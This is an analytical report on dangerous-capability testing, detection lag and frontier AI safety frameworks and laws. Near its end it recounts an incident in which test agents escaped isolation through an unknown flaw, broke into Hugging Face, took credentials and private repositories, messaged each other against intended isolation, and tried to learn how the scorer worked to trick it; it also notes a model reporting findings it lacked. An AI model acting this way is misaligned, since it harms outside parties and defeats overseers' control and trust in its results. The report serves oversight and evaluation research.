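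OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports a test that tempted the models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing a very hard task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the four weeks of notice can't explain all of the improvement.

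One of the biggest responses had a different cause. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks because its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it held back larger training runs for longer. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI hadn't classified any earlier model as Critical, so the harm came from models below the top threshold on OpenAI's own assessment. Even an early warning about that threshold would not have covered this harm.

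### Why tests lag behind capability

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical explanation of late warnings. They place all dangers on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and use four quantities:

- *yₜ* is the AI system's true level of danger at time *t*, which testers can't observe directly.
- *y\** is the threshold.
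- *r*(*y*) is the detection rate, which describes how good the tests are at revealing a capability at level *y*.
- *ŷ* is the testers' estimate, the highest level at which any test has detected a capability.

The estimate is based on the assumption that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Tests lag because a system's most advanced capabilities are its newest, and some of the tests for them will miss them.

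The chance that the tests have not yet detected anything above the threshold is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y\** to *yₜ*.

If the detection rate has the same value *k* at every level, this becomes exp(−*k*(*yₜ* − *y\**)). The further the system is past the threshold, the less likely it is that every test has missed this, because more tests could have revealed it.

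Suppose the threshold is at level 5. The table compares a weak set of tests with one that has four times the detection rate. These rates fit the results Bova and colleagues report for their own example.

| True level of the system | Chance of a missed crossing, *k* = 0.5 | Chance of a missed crossing, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 14% |
| 7 | 37% | 2% |
| 10 | 8% | almost 0 |

When the true level is well above zero, the average estimate is too low by about 1/*k* levels, which is two levels for the weak tests and half a level for the strong ones. If each level were a doubling of the time horizon, the weak tests would typically show a horizon a quarter as long as the true one.

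If the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing through level 10 rises from 8% to 41% with the weak tests. With the strong tests, it rises only to about 9%, because they usually detect the crossing between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold is well above level 6, even the strong tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

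AISI's narrow suite also had many short tasks and only six that were eight hours or longer. Similarly, OpenAI replaced a set of capture-the-flag challenges that models had mastered with 63 others that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, released five months after GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 96.7% on the replacement set.

### Where to spend the testing effort

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between tests near the level of today's best systems and tests of more severe dangers. Bova and colleagues recommend doing some of both. An example with their formula shows why. Suppose the threshold is still at 5 and the budget can pay for a detection rate of either 2 over half the scale or 1 over all of it.

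| How the tester spends the budget | Average estimate when the true level is 5 | Chance of having detected the crossing by level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All on levels 0 to 5 | 4.5 | 0% |
| All on levels 5 to 10 | 0 | 86% |
| Evenly over all levels | 4.0 | 63% |

The first tester sees the danger rising but has no test that can detect when it crosses the threshold. The second will probably detect the crossing soon after it happens but gets no warning, because the estimate stays at zero until the danger reaches the threshold. A tester who splits the tests evenly does each job slightly worse than the one who specializes in it, but avoids both failures.

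Seeing the trend is useful for more than preparation. If testers check only whether a model has crossed the threshold, and keep finding that it hasn't, people may conclude that the threshold is far away and spend less on testing. The threshold may also be too high, in which case harm could come before a model reaches it, as happened with the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI had split its effort in roughly this way. It used capture-the-flag challenges to measure progress towards and beyond High, and a search for flaws in real software to measure the distance to Critical. By July, scores on the challenges were close to the maximum, but progress on the search was still partial. OpenAI used the search result, as intended, to rule out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same result could also have served as an alert for the next model.

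Bova and colleagues also warn against starting late. A tester who delays has to build more tests in less time and has fewer past results for estimating how capable the next system will be. Bova and colleagues simulate a market in which competition makes developers cut spending on new tests as their systems improve. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, but the error jumps just past the threshold. This would be especially bad because years of accurate results would have given people confidence in the tests.

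The framework is better for comparing strategies than for predicting a date. Its numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say they couldn't estimate detection rates for real tests. Real dangers also don't fit on one scale, since a system may be excellent at finding flaws and poor at deciding which ones matter. Developers can also act without waiting for a detection, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. This removes much of the lag but causes some false alarms.

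### Can weaker models be used to forecast stronger ones?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of current models can't reliably forecast the abilities of future ones, since the precursor skills that come before dangerous ones may appear too late to give a warning. Even a better way of prompting a model could improve both kinds of skill at once.

In cyber, skills appeared in an order that could give warning. Models learned to solve beginner tasks before expert ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol could find promising flaws before Astra could turn such flaws into complete attacks. The worst case, in which a dangerous capability arrives with no precursor, didn't happen. But this is one path in one field, so it doesn't show that skills in biology or AI research will appear in the same order.

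The forecasts of timing were much worse. AISI's trend underestimated the pace of progress in November and again in February. OpenAI correctly predicted that models would soon reach its High capability threshold, but "the near future" was vague enough to mean either two months or ten.

Scaling laws based on training compute could in principle give firmer dates, but models can also improve without more compute, through better algorithms or tools, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. Most test scores also have a ceiling. A straight line through OpenAI's scores of 27% and 76% reaches 100% early in January 2026. After that, the line can't show how many models away Critical is, because the test contains nothing harder.

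Earlier evidence was qualitative. For the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues tested the first Gemini models and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. In 2024, Bova and colleagues cited the paper as a sign that AI systems were beginning to show dangerous capabilities. The Gemini findings described the models fairly and correctly indicated the direction of change, but they gave no way to predict that a model would reach Critical in cyber in 2026.

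Experts haven't reliably forecast better than trend lines, and they have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most of the people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed underestimated the research agent's engineering, while Hong and colleagues expected far more novices with AI to finish the laboratory tasks than did. According to Naam, extrapolations of METR's chart also predicted faster progress than occurred on real work inside OpenAI. A developer therefore can't correct its forecasts just by assuming that every capability will arrive sooner.

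Barnett and Thiergart are right that these tests can't reliably predict when models will reach dangerous capability levels. But the tests did show that capability was rising quickly and which skills were still missing, and that was enough for OpenAI to prepare before its models reached the High threshold.

How much a bad forecast matters depends on the kind of risk. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse, a developer surprised by a new model can still test it thoroughly and strengthen its safeguards before release, or not release it. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. For a misaligned model, testing after training may be too late, because training and internal use can be dangerous. The 27 days of notice before Astra's release came after OpenAI had been using the model internally, in some cases under weaker security than it later required. To respond to that risk in time, a developer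 would have to test repeatedly during training and tighten its internal security as soon as the model partly succeeds on a test for the next threshold.

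## What do companies and laws require when a model is below the threshold?

The simplest rule is that a model below every threshold needs no special safeguards. Google follows a rule like this in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release, because the model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to serious harm. Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company's Safety Advisory Group recommend taking no further action if a model's scores on automated tests stay below marks that OpenAI set in advance.

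A verdict of "below" therefore spares a developer a lot of work. At OpenAI, these duties begin at the High level:

- In biology and chemistry, OpenAI needs security controls on the model and, before release, safeguards against misuse.
- In cyber, it needs both of these, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.
- In AI self-improvement, it needs only the security controls.

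At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A model just short of High might be almost as capable as one just past it, yet the framework requires none of these safeguards for it. Such an abrupt change in requirements is a problem when test scores are uncertain, and both companies make it more gradual. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding whether it has. It also publishes test results for major releases whether or not the model has reached High. Google has gone further by adding lower levels with their own requirements.

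### Google's tracked capability levels

Google's main thresholds, called critical capability levels, concern severe harm. Google added tracked capability levels, which concern significant but not severe harm, to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner", according to an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

Google's tracked levels differ from its alert thresholds. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google expects that it or a successor may soon reach a critical level. A model at a tracked level is one that Google thinks could already contribute to significant harm.

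Google has defined two tracked levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the first if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. It reaches the second if it can learn enough about its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

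At the CBRN tracked level, Google has to build safeguards, test how well they hold up and estimate the remaining risk. An internal governance body must accept that risk before Google releases the model outside the company. Google names no security standard for this level, so security only has to be adequate, for instance by matching what other developers do for similar models. At the critical level, Google also has to write a safety case, and it recommends a security standard that includes defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

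At the stealth level, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment. The assessment also covers risky uses inside the company, such as having the model build security infrastructure or automate AI research. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Google can also accept the risk at this level without safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. Relying on this judgement is a weak point, because models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and a model at this level is by definition good at working out its situation.

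Google's framework has no tracked level for cyberattack or harmful manipulation. A model that could contribute to significant but not severe cyberattacks might trigger nothing under the framework unless it also reached the alert threshold. Google applies some safeguards to all its models, but the framework doesn't make them depend on this kind of risk.

### Where does significant harm become severe?

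A commentator at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, welcomes the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and thinks other companies should consider something similar, but objects that Google doesn't explain the difference between significant and severe harm, which is all that separates the tracked CBRN level from the critical one.

Suppose a model would help someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 200 people. That is above the 50 deaths in OpenAI's legal definition of systemic risk but well below the harm covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Google gives no figure, so it could defensibly put the model at either level, and that choice would determine whether it had to write a safety case.

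The commentator also finds the stealth level vague, since Google doesn't specify which tests would show that a model has reached it. The phrase "cannot rule out" makes this vagueness more serious. Under a strict reading, a model would be treated as having reached the level whenever good tests are lacking, so many capable models would be there already. A more relaxed reader could decide that a model is below the level after a few reassuring results. The commentator considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

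Outsiders have little chance to correct a poor judgement. Google may involve outside experts "as needed" but doesn't commit to when or how. It also doesn't specify who inside the company can block a release. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety, Google aims to inform governments, but it doesn't state the same aim for tracked levels.

### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

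OpenAI's first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. OpenAI explained that the lower levels "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. The two it kept map to specific commitments, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

There is a good case for this, because assigning a label that doesn't change what a company does takes effort and may give a false impression of control. The blogger thezvi concedes much of this case in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, writing that every model OpenAI would make was at least Low, any decent one was by then at least Medium, and everyone agreed that Medium models could be released.

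Medium was unused in the sense that crossing from Low to Medium had no consequences. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, but that promise concerned the boundary between Medium and High, which remained when OpenAI dropped the name Medium.

Thezvi still wanted to keep the lower levels because they helped people compare models. He had used them to build a scale from 0 (no danger) to 4 (Critical), on which he gave GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) about 2.1 for cyber and 1.5 for persuasion. With only High and Critical, models at 2.1 and 2.9 are classified the same way, although the second is much closer to needing safeguards. The old levels also led people to ask how dangerous a Medium model was and what might change that.

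Events in cyber support both sides. OpenAI's test scores showed its models approaching High well before February 2026, so the company didn't need a Medium label to anticipate this. But outsiders need some expertise to interpret a rise from 27% to 76% on hacking challenges, and a published level would have been easier to understand. In 2025, Thezvi was also concerned about how quickly a model might go from High to Critical in cyber, which took OpenAI's models about seven months.

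OpenAI could have kept the Medium level and attached requirements to it, much as Google did with its tracked levels a year later. The removal of the Medium label probably matters less than the lack of any required safeguards below High.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, another critic finds the new framework's overall structure more sensible than the old one's but calls the framework totally inadequate, especially for risks from misalignment. The critic adds that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

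### The three tiers of OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI brought back a lower level in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. The framework sorts models into three tiers in each of three fields. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for that risk than testing beforehand.

| Field | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
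|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Helps with known attack methods at most | Removes obstacles to attacks at scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
| CBRN | Offers little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help with making known biological or chemical threats | Enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the whole engineering process itself |
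| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only when heavily prompted | Works at about expert level; can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control |

Tier 1 roughly combines the old Low and Medium levels, so it doesn't distinguish a model that offers almost nothing dangerous from one that is close to Tier 2. OpenAI chooses safeguards according to the model and how it will be used, rather than fixing them for each tier.

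In cyber and CBRN, the capability descriptions for Tiers 2 and 3 closely match those for High and Critical, even though OpenAI lowered the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic. If 50 deaths are enough, a less capable model could contribute to a catastrophe, so one would expect lower thresholds. For instance, minor help to an expert falls within Tier 1, but an expert who was already close to succeeding might need only minor help to kill more than 50 people.

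The governance framework departs from the simple rule by requiring OpenAI to record, for any model it covers, why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. For a below-threshold model, such a condition might be the arrival of much better scaffolds or a plan to let customers fine-tune the model. The record makes it clearer when OpenAI needs to test the model again.

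### When OpenAI can't rule out a threshold

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. It did this in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold for cybersecurity. Under this practice, OpenAI has to show that a model is below the threshold before it can skip the safeguards.

A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the expected harm they would prevent if it is. The safeguards are worth having when

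*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold is enough to justify them. Tests can often show that the chance is lower than this when a model is far below the threshold, making the safeguards unnecessary, but few tests can do so when the model is near it.

The drawback is that the label becomes less informative. A model rated High may have shown the capability, or OpenAI may only have failed to rule it out, and readers can tell which only from the accompanying documents. OpenAI also says it has followed this practice "out of an abundance of caution" and doesn't commit to doing so every time.

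OpenAI's handling of Astra in August shows how much discretion this leaves. OpenAI said it was following the same principle as in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached High in biology. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it hadn't classified Astra as Critical. It paused only part of the work on the model, whereas a Critical classification could have meant halting all further development.

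### Has OpenAI's new framework appeared?

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it announced it was rewriting the document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, it classified Astra as Critical. As of late November, it doesn't appear to have published the new version.

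On 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that the company still used the old levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and its predecessor High.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its published policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI now requires this system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had judged Sol to be below Critical, so the requirement in effect creates a new level below Critical, defined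 by comparison with a known model instead of by a particular harm.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so with a fixed budget OpenAI can do about 83% as much training as before (1 ÷ 1.2). OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in shows what can go wrong when safeguards depend on a capability estimate that is too low.

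By November, some of the new requirements no longer depended on such estimates. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools and thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access. A model also has to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. A model below Critical, or even below High, would still go through these reviews.

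It is less clear who will make the threshold judgements. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. Constantin reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports. The GovAI commentator sees them as a step towards assessing and communicating the overall risk from a company's models. Anthropic has also said it will seek outside review of these reports under certain conditions, a more specific commitment than Google's.

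Reporting on overall risk suits models below a threshold, because a model can add to the risk without crossing the threshold. A good Risk Report should explain how the risk has changed since the last model. Readers can't learn this if they are told only that the model is below CB-2, Anthropic's higher chemical and biological threshold.

The reports are useful only to the extent that outsiders can check their reasoning. Anthropic changed some of its thresholds between reports, so when a verdict changes, readers have to find out whether the cause was the model or a new definition of the threshold.

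### What the laws require

The main laws apply to developers and models mostly on the basis of training compute and revenue, and they don't set capability thresholds of their own. A developer therefore still has legal duties for a model that passes all its dangerous-capability tests.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the Code, a developer defines its own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It assesses the model before release and sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. OpenAI also has to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework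 for enterprises*.

The Code sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. A model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the older model on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from a negligible margin of error), and no known difference between the two could be expected to increase the risk. The developer then doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators, but it still has to assess and report on the model.

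California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, even if they are reassuring. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and must report critical safety incidents whether or not the model had crossed a threshold.

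New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is broadly similar for large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

These laws mainly require developers to explain their judgements. None would have required OpenAI to restore the Medium level or Google to define "severe". A developer that sets high thresholds can comply fully and still find that most of its models need no special safeguards.

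### Updates and smaller models

Companies also do less for models that closely resemble ones they have already assessed. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that was below High, unless there is reason to think the new version's capabilities have grown significantly. Google checks each new version on general benchmarks and may run shorter early-warning tests. It repeats the full assessment if the gains could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

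If a developer compared each version only with the one before it, ten successive gains of 3% would each look negligible but compound to about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Google avoids this by comparing new versions with the last one that had a full assessment. The EU's Code offers similar protection by requiring any newer reference model to have been through the full process itself.

The table summarises what each system requires for models below its main thresholds.

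| System | Lower levels | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, alert thresholds | One below each critical level | A model may soon reach the critical level | Closer assessment and a response plan |
| Google, CBRN | Tracked level | Material risk of attacks that do significant harm | Safeguards and acceptance of the remaining risk before external release |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | Tracked level | Google can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control | Periodic risk assessments, including of risky internal uses |
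| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None since 2025 | Release of a new frontier model | Tests and published results; no special safeguards if below High |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 1 | The law covers the model | A written case that the risk is acceptable, and when that might change |
| OpenAI, practice since August 2026 | Sol's capability | Reinforcement learning on a model at least that capable | Monitoring at every token |
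| Anthropic | CB-1, below CB-2 | Publication of a Risk Report | An account of overall risk, with outside review under certain conditions |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers set by the developer | Release of a model with systemic risk | Assessment and a report; no outside evaluators needed if similar to a model already judged safe |
| California | Thresholds set by the developer | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Published summaries of risk assessments |
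| New York, from 2027 | Thresholds set by the developer | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours |

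## Is it worth measuring models that are not yet dangerous?

Companies and regulators now expect developers to test models that nobody thinks could cause a catastrophe. Some of the people most worried about AI have doubted that this helps. Tests cost money and take up experts' time, the results can help others build more capable models, and in July 2026 one test turned into a real cyberattack.

### Christiano's argument for sharing results

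Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the team that became METR, argued in 2023 that people should share what current models can and can't do. Some others in AI safety feared that this would attract investment and speed up AI. He thought it might, a little, but that it would lower the risk anyway. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People prepare badly for capabilities they underestimate. A developer may spend too little on security, and even a cautious one may rely on a precaution that its model can defeat.
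2. Unless there is a major accident first, governments will respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do.
3. Sharing that evidence speeds up AI, because investors may spend more and researchers may see what to fix.
4. The speed-up is small. AI companies already know their models well and are already pushing hard, so outsiders learn the most from published results.
5. Some of the lost time comes back later, because easy improvements that someone makes now are no longer there to make.

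Christiano guessed that a better understanding of capabilities could cut the risk by tens of percent. He estimated that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the downsides, but called this a wild guess.

The fifth step can be written as a formula. Suppose that speeding up AI by one day now slows it by *r* days later, and that a later day is worth *v* times as much, because more people will be working on safety and will have more relevant models to study. The net gain, measured in present days, is

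*r* × *v* − 1

For work on AI agents, Christiano put *r* at about 0.5, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.9, and *v* at about 2. The net gain is then about zero, with a range from −1 to +0.8, so he was ambivalent about speeding up agents.

He chose that value of *r* when companies were investing far less in agents than in larger models, which left many easy improvements. They now invest heavily in agents, so *r* is probably lower and each day of acceleration does more harm, which makes the fifth step weaker than it was in 2023. But that investment also means an outside group's test results are unlikely to speed up agents by much, which strengthens the fourth step.

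Christiano also thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, since they work in steps that people can read. A critic replied that companies would train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them harder to oversee. The critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, so the case for sharing doesn't depend on who was right about agents.

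The first step has held up best, since OpenAI left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored after underestimating it.

### What can testers learn from a harmless model?

In a 2023 talk, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, distinguished between testing for precursor skills and testing whether a particular model is itself a catastrophic risk. Most groups at the time were running cheap, automated tests of precursors. Her team was doing the second kind of testing, which needs experts to spend a long time with each model.

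Researchers tested whether models could copy themselves to new servers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one task, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had to find where a program used a certain setting. Its search returned nothing, but it still wrote a summary of its findings.

Even when a model is obviously harmless, the way it fails can show how close it is to a dangerous capability. Barnes described correcting a model's mistakes by hand to see whether it then finished the task or ran into several new problems. A model that needs one correction is much closer to the capability than one that needs fifty, though both score zero without help.

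When a model is far below a threshold, testers can quickly rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, and they learn more from studying precursor capabilities. Near the threshold, models often score close to the maximum on precursor tests, and only a direct test can determine whether they could cause a catastrophe.

Barnes also thought that such tests could relieve the pressure to compete. A developer might release a risky model because it expects a rival to do so. If both have agreed in advance to stop when a specific test shows danger, neither has to be the first to stop. This only works if both trust the test before either has a model that fails it.

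In 2024, Beth Barnes told the podcast host Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that tests will eventually stop providing much safety. A model that can gather resources and improve its own tools could put more effort into drawing out its abilities than any tester did, so testing is most useful before models reach that point.

### Tests take time to build

Starting early also gives researchers time to build tests before they are needed. In November 2023, when AI agents could do little, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for proposals for ways to test them. Models soon became capable enough to warrant such tests. The British and American AI safety institutes used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, to check Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

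By early 2025, some of those tests were becoming too easy, and Open Philanthropy was asking for harder ones. It expected projects to take six months to two years. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber in just under seven months, so a team that started building a test for Critical when a model reached High could easily have finished too late.

Expertise also takes time to build. Eight days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were working inside OpenAI to find out why. People who had never studied how agents behave could hardly have started so quickly.

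### Do published tests become targets?

A published test gives people a score to compete over, and a test of hacking skill can become a contest to build better hackers.

This has happened to some extent. *Training Language Model Agents to Find* (2025) introduced CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 hacking challenges for training models. After training on 486 successful attempts, agents scored up to 11.6 percentage points higher on the three published tests used to measure improvement, which included Cybench. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, 2026) reports gains of up to 13.1 points on the same tests after training on synthetic records of attempts.

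Researchers therefore used a test that governments relied on for safety to see how much they had improved models' hacking skills. Both projects trained their models on material other than the test, so the gains probably reflect real skill more than memorised answers.

It is much less clear that Cybench caused any of this. Hacking competitions are older than language models, and the researchers had two other tests to use. The best CTF-Dojo model scored 31.9%, a record for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). That score only rivalled existing systems, so the work helped smaller models catch up.

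If training on 486 examples can add more than ten points to a model's score, a developer that tests an open-weight model without such training will underestimate what users can do with it.

The objection is strongest for hard, public, automatically scored tests of skills that companies want to sell, such as software engineering. It is weaker for skills with little commercial value, such as evading biosecurity screening. Testers can also make a test less useful as a target by keeping the questions private.

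As another remedy, a reader of Christiano's argument proposed publishing only the best result on each task across all models, so that no company could boast about its own. Christiano's colleagues had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. But then outsiders can't tell which model is approaching a threshold, which is often what they most need to know.

### Does testing take effort away from alignment?

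eggsyntax and ncase (2025), in *Numberwang*, describe a small experiment on whether models can do science. A model had to discover a hidden rule about lists of numbers by proposing hypotheses and testing them. The results were ambiguous. Most models did badly, but the best showed some promise.

In the comments, a critic objected that this was neither alignment nor safety work. The critic argued that benchmarks let AI teams show off their systems and raise money, so a test that forecasts a capability also helps bring it about. One of the authors replied that the same objection would apply to any measurement of what models can do. The author added that if people are going to keep building stronger AI, it is hard to see how they could keep it safe without understanding its capabilities.

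The critic doubted that the argument was so general and suggested looking for tests that would be useless for boasting. The author agreed that the experiment wasn't alignment work and planned to move to alignment research afterwards. They had also deliberately put little effort into improving the models' performance, to avoid publishing a method for making models better at science. Another commenter thought this was the wrong worry, since a good benchmark would probably speed up progress more than any such method. For that commenter, a key uncertainty was whether the big companies already had equally good tests of their own.

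The author is more convincing on the main point, because not knowing what models can do wouldn't stop companies from building stronger ones. But the reply shows only that someone should measure capabilities. The critic could accept that and still think this particular test was a poor use of a researcher's time.

Even an inexpensive test may not be worth running if nobody can interpret its results. *Numberwang*, for example, had no human baseline, so readers couldn't tell how bad the models' results were. In a similar classic experiment, only about 20% of people found the rule, although that experiment began with a misleading example. When a commenter asked for a baseline, the author agreed that it would help but had limited resources.

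The trade-off also depends on who does the testing. An alignment researcher who spends a year on benchmarks loses a year of alignment research, but a virologist who builds a biology test probably wouldn't have worked on alignment anyway. The two fields also depend on each other. Barnes pointed out in 2023 that models were safe only because they were incapable, so their alignment hardly mattered yet. Capability tests show when models become capable enough for their alignment to matter.

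### Can repeated passes make people complacent?

If model after model passes, people may come to think that the danger is remote, even if the tests were too easy.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a set of tests never raises a false alarm and catches 80% of dangerous models. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

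Suppose the developer repeats the tests three times and the model passes each time. If the tests miss a dangerous model because they don't cover the relevant skill, they will miss it every time, and the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 2.2%. A developer that treated the four results as independent would calculate about 0.02%, which is more than a hundred times too low.

Testers can reduce false comfort by stating clearly what a test can rule out, but a company that wants to release a model still has an incentive to read the results generously. The risk of false comfort is a serious objection to repeating the same tests and calling the model safe, but a weaker one to testing in general, since people without results can be complacent too. A developer can also guard against false comfort by adding harder tests before models master the old ones.

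### What could attackers learn?

Test results can reveal that an attack is possible, which model is best at it and how to get the model to do it. The first two would mostly come out anyway, because users can discover them by trying. The third is more dangerous. A description of the prompts and tools that made a model succeed could save an attacker weeks of work.

Barnes recognised this risk in 2023, and her team's default was not to publish the techniques it discovered. Christiano wanted the team to eventually share considerably more, including transcripts and details of how its agents worked. His case for openness is much stronger for scores than for methods, since policymakers need to know that a model can do something dangerous but rarely need to know how.

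One result suggests that methods for getting more out of a model are worth keeping private. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, METR's team forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get more out of the model than the team had. Barnes told Filan that the public's progress was at the low end of what the team expected. If the public is slow to find better methods, publishing one gives attackers a method they might not have found for a while.

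Defenders also need details, because they can't fix a flaw they don't know about. The common compromise in computer security is to tell the affected company first and publish later. This works less well in biology, because there is no equivalent of a software update that makes people immune to a virus.

### When a test broke into another company

ExploitGym tests whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. The paper that introduced it came out on 11 May 2026 (Willison, 2026). In July, OpenAI used the test to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work.

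The agents had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal service. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face after inferring that it might host material related to the test. They reached parts of its production systems, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories.

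METR and Redwood investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributed most of the activity to the prototype and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

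OpenAI first reported that the models were after the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The models had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they treated it as a risk that the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

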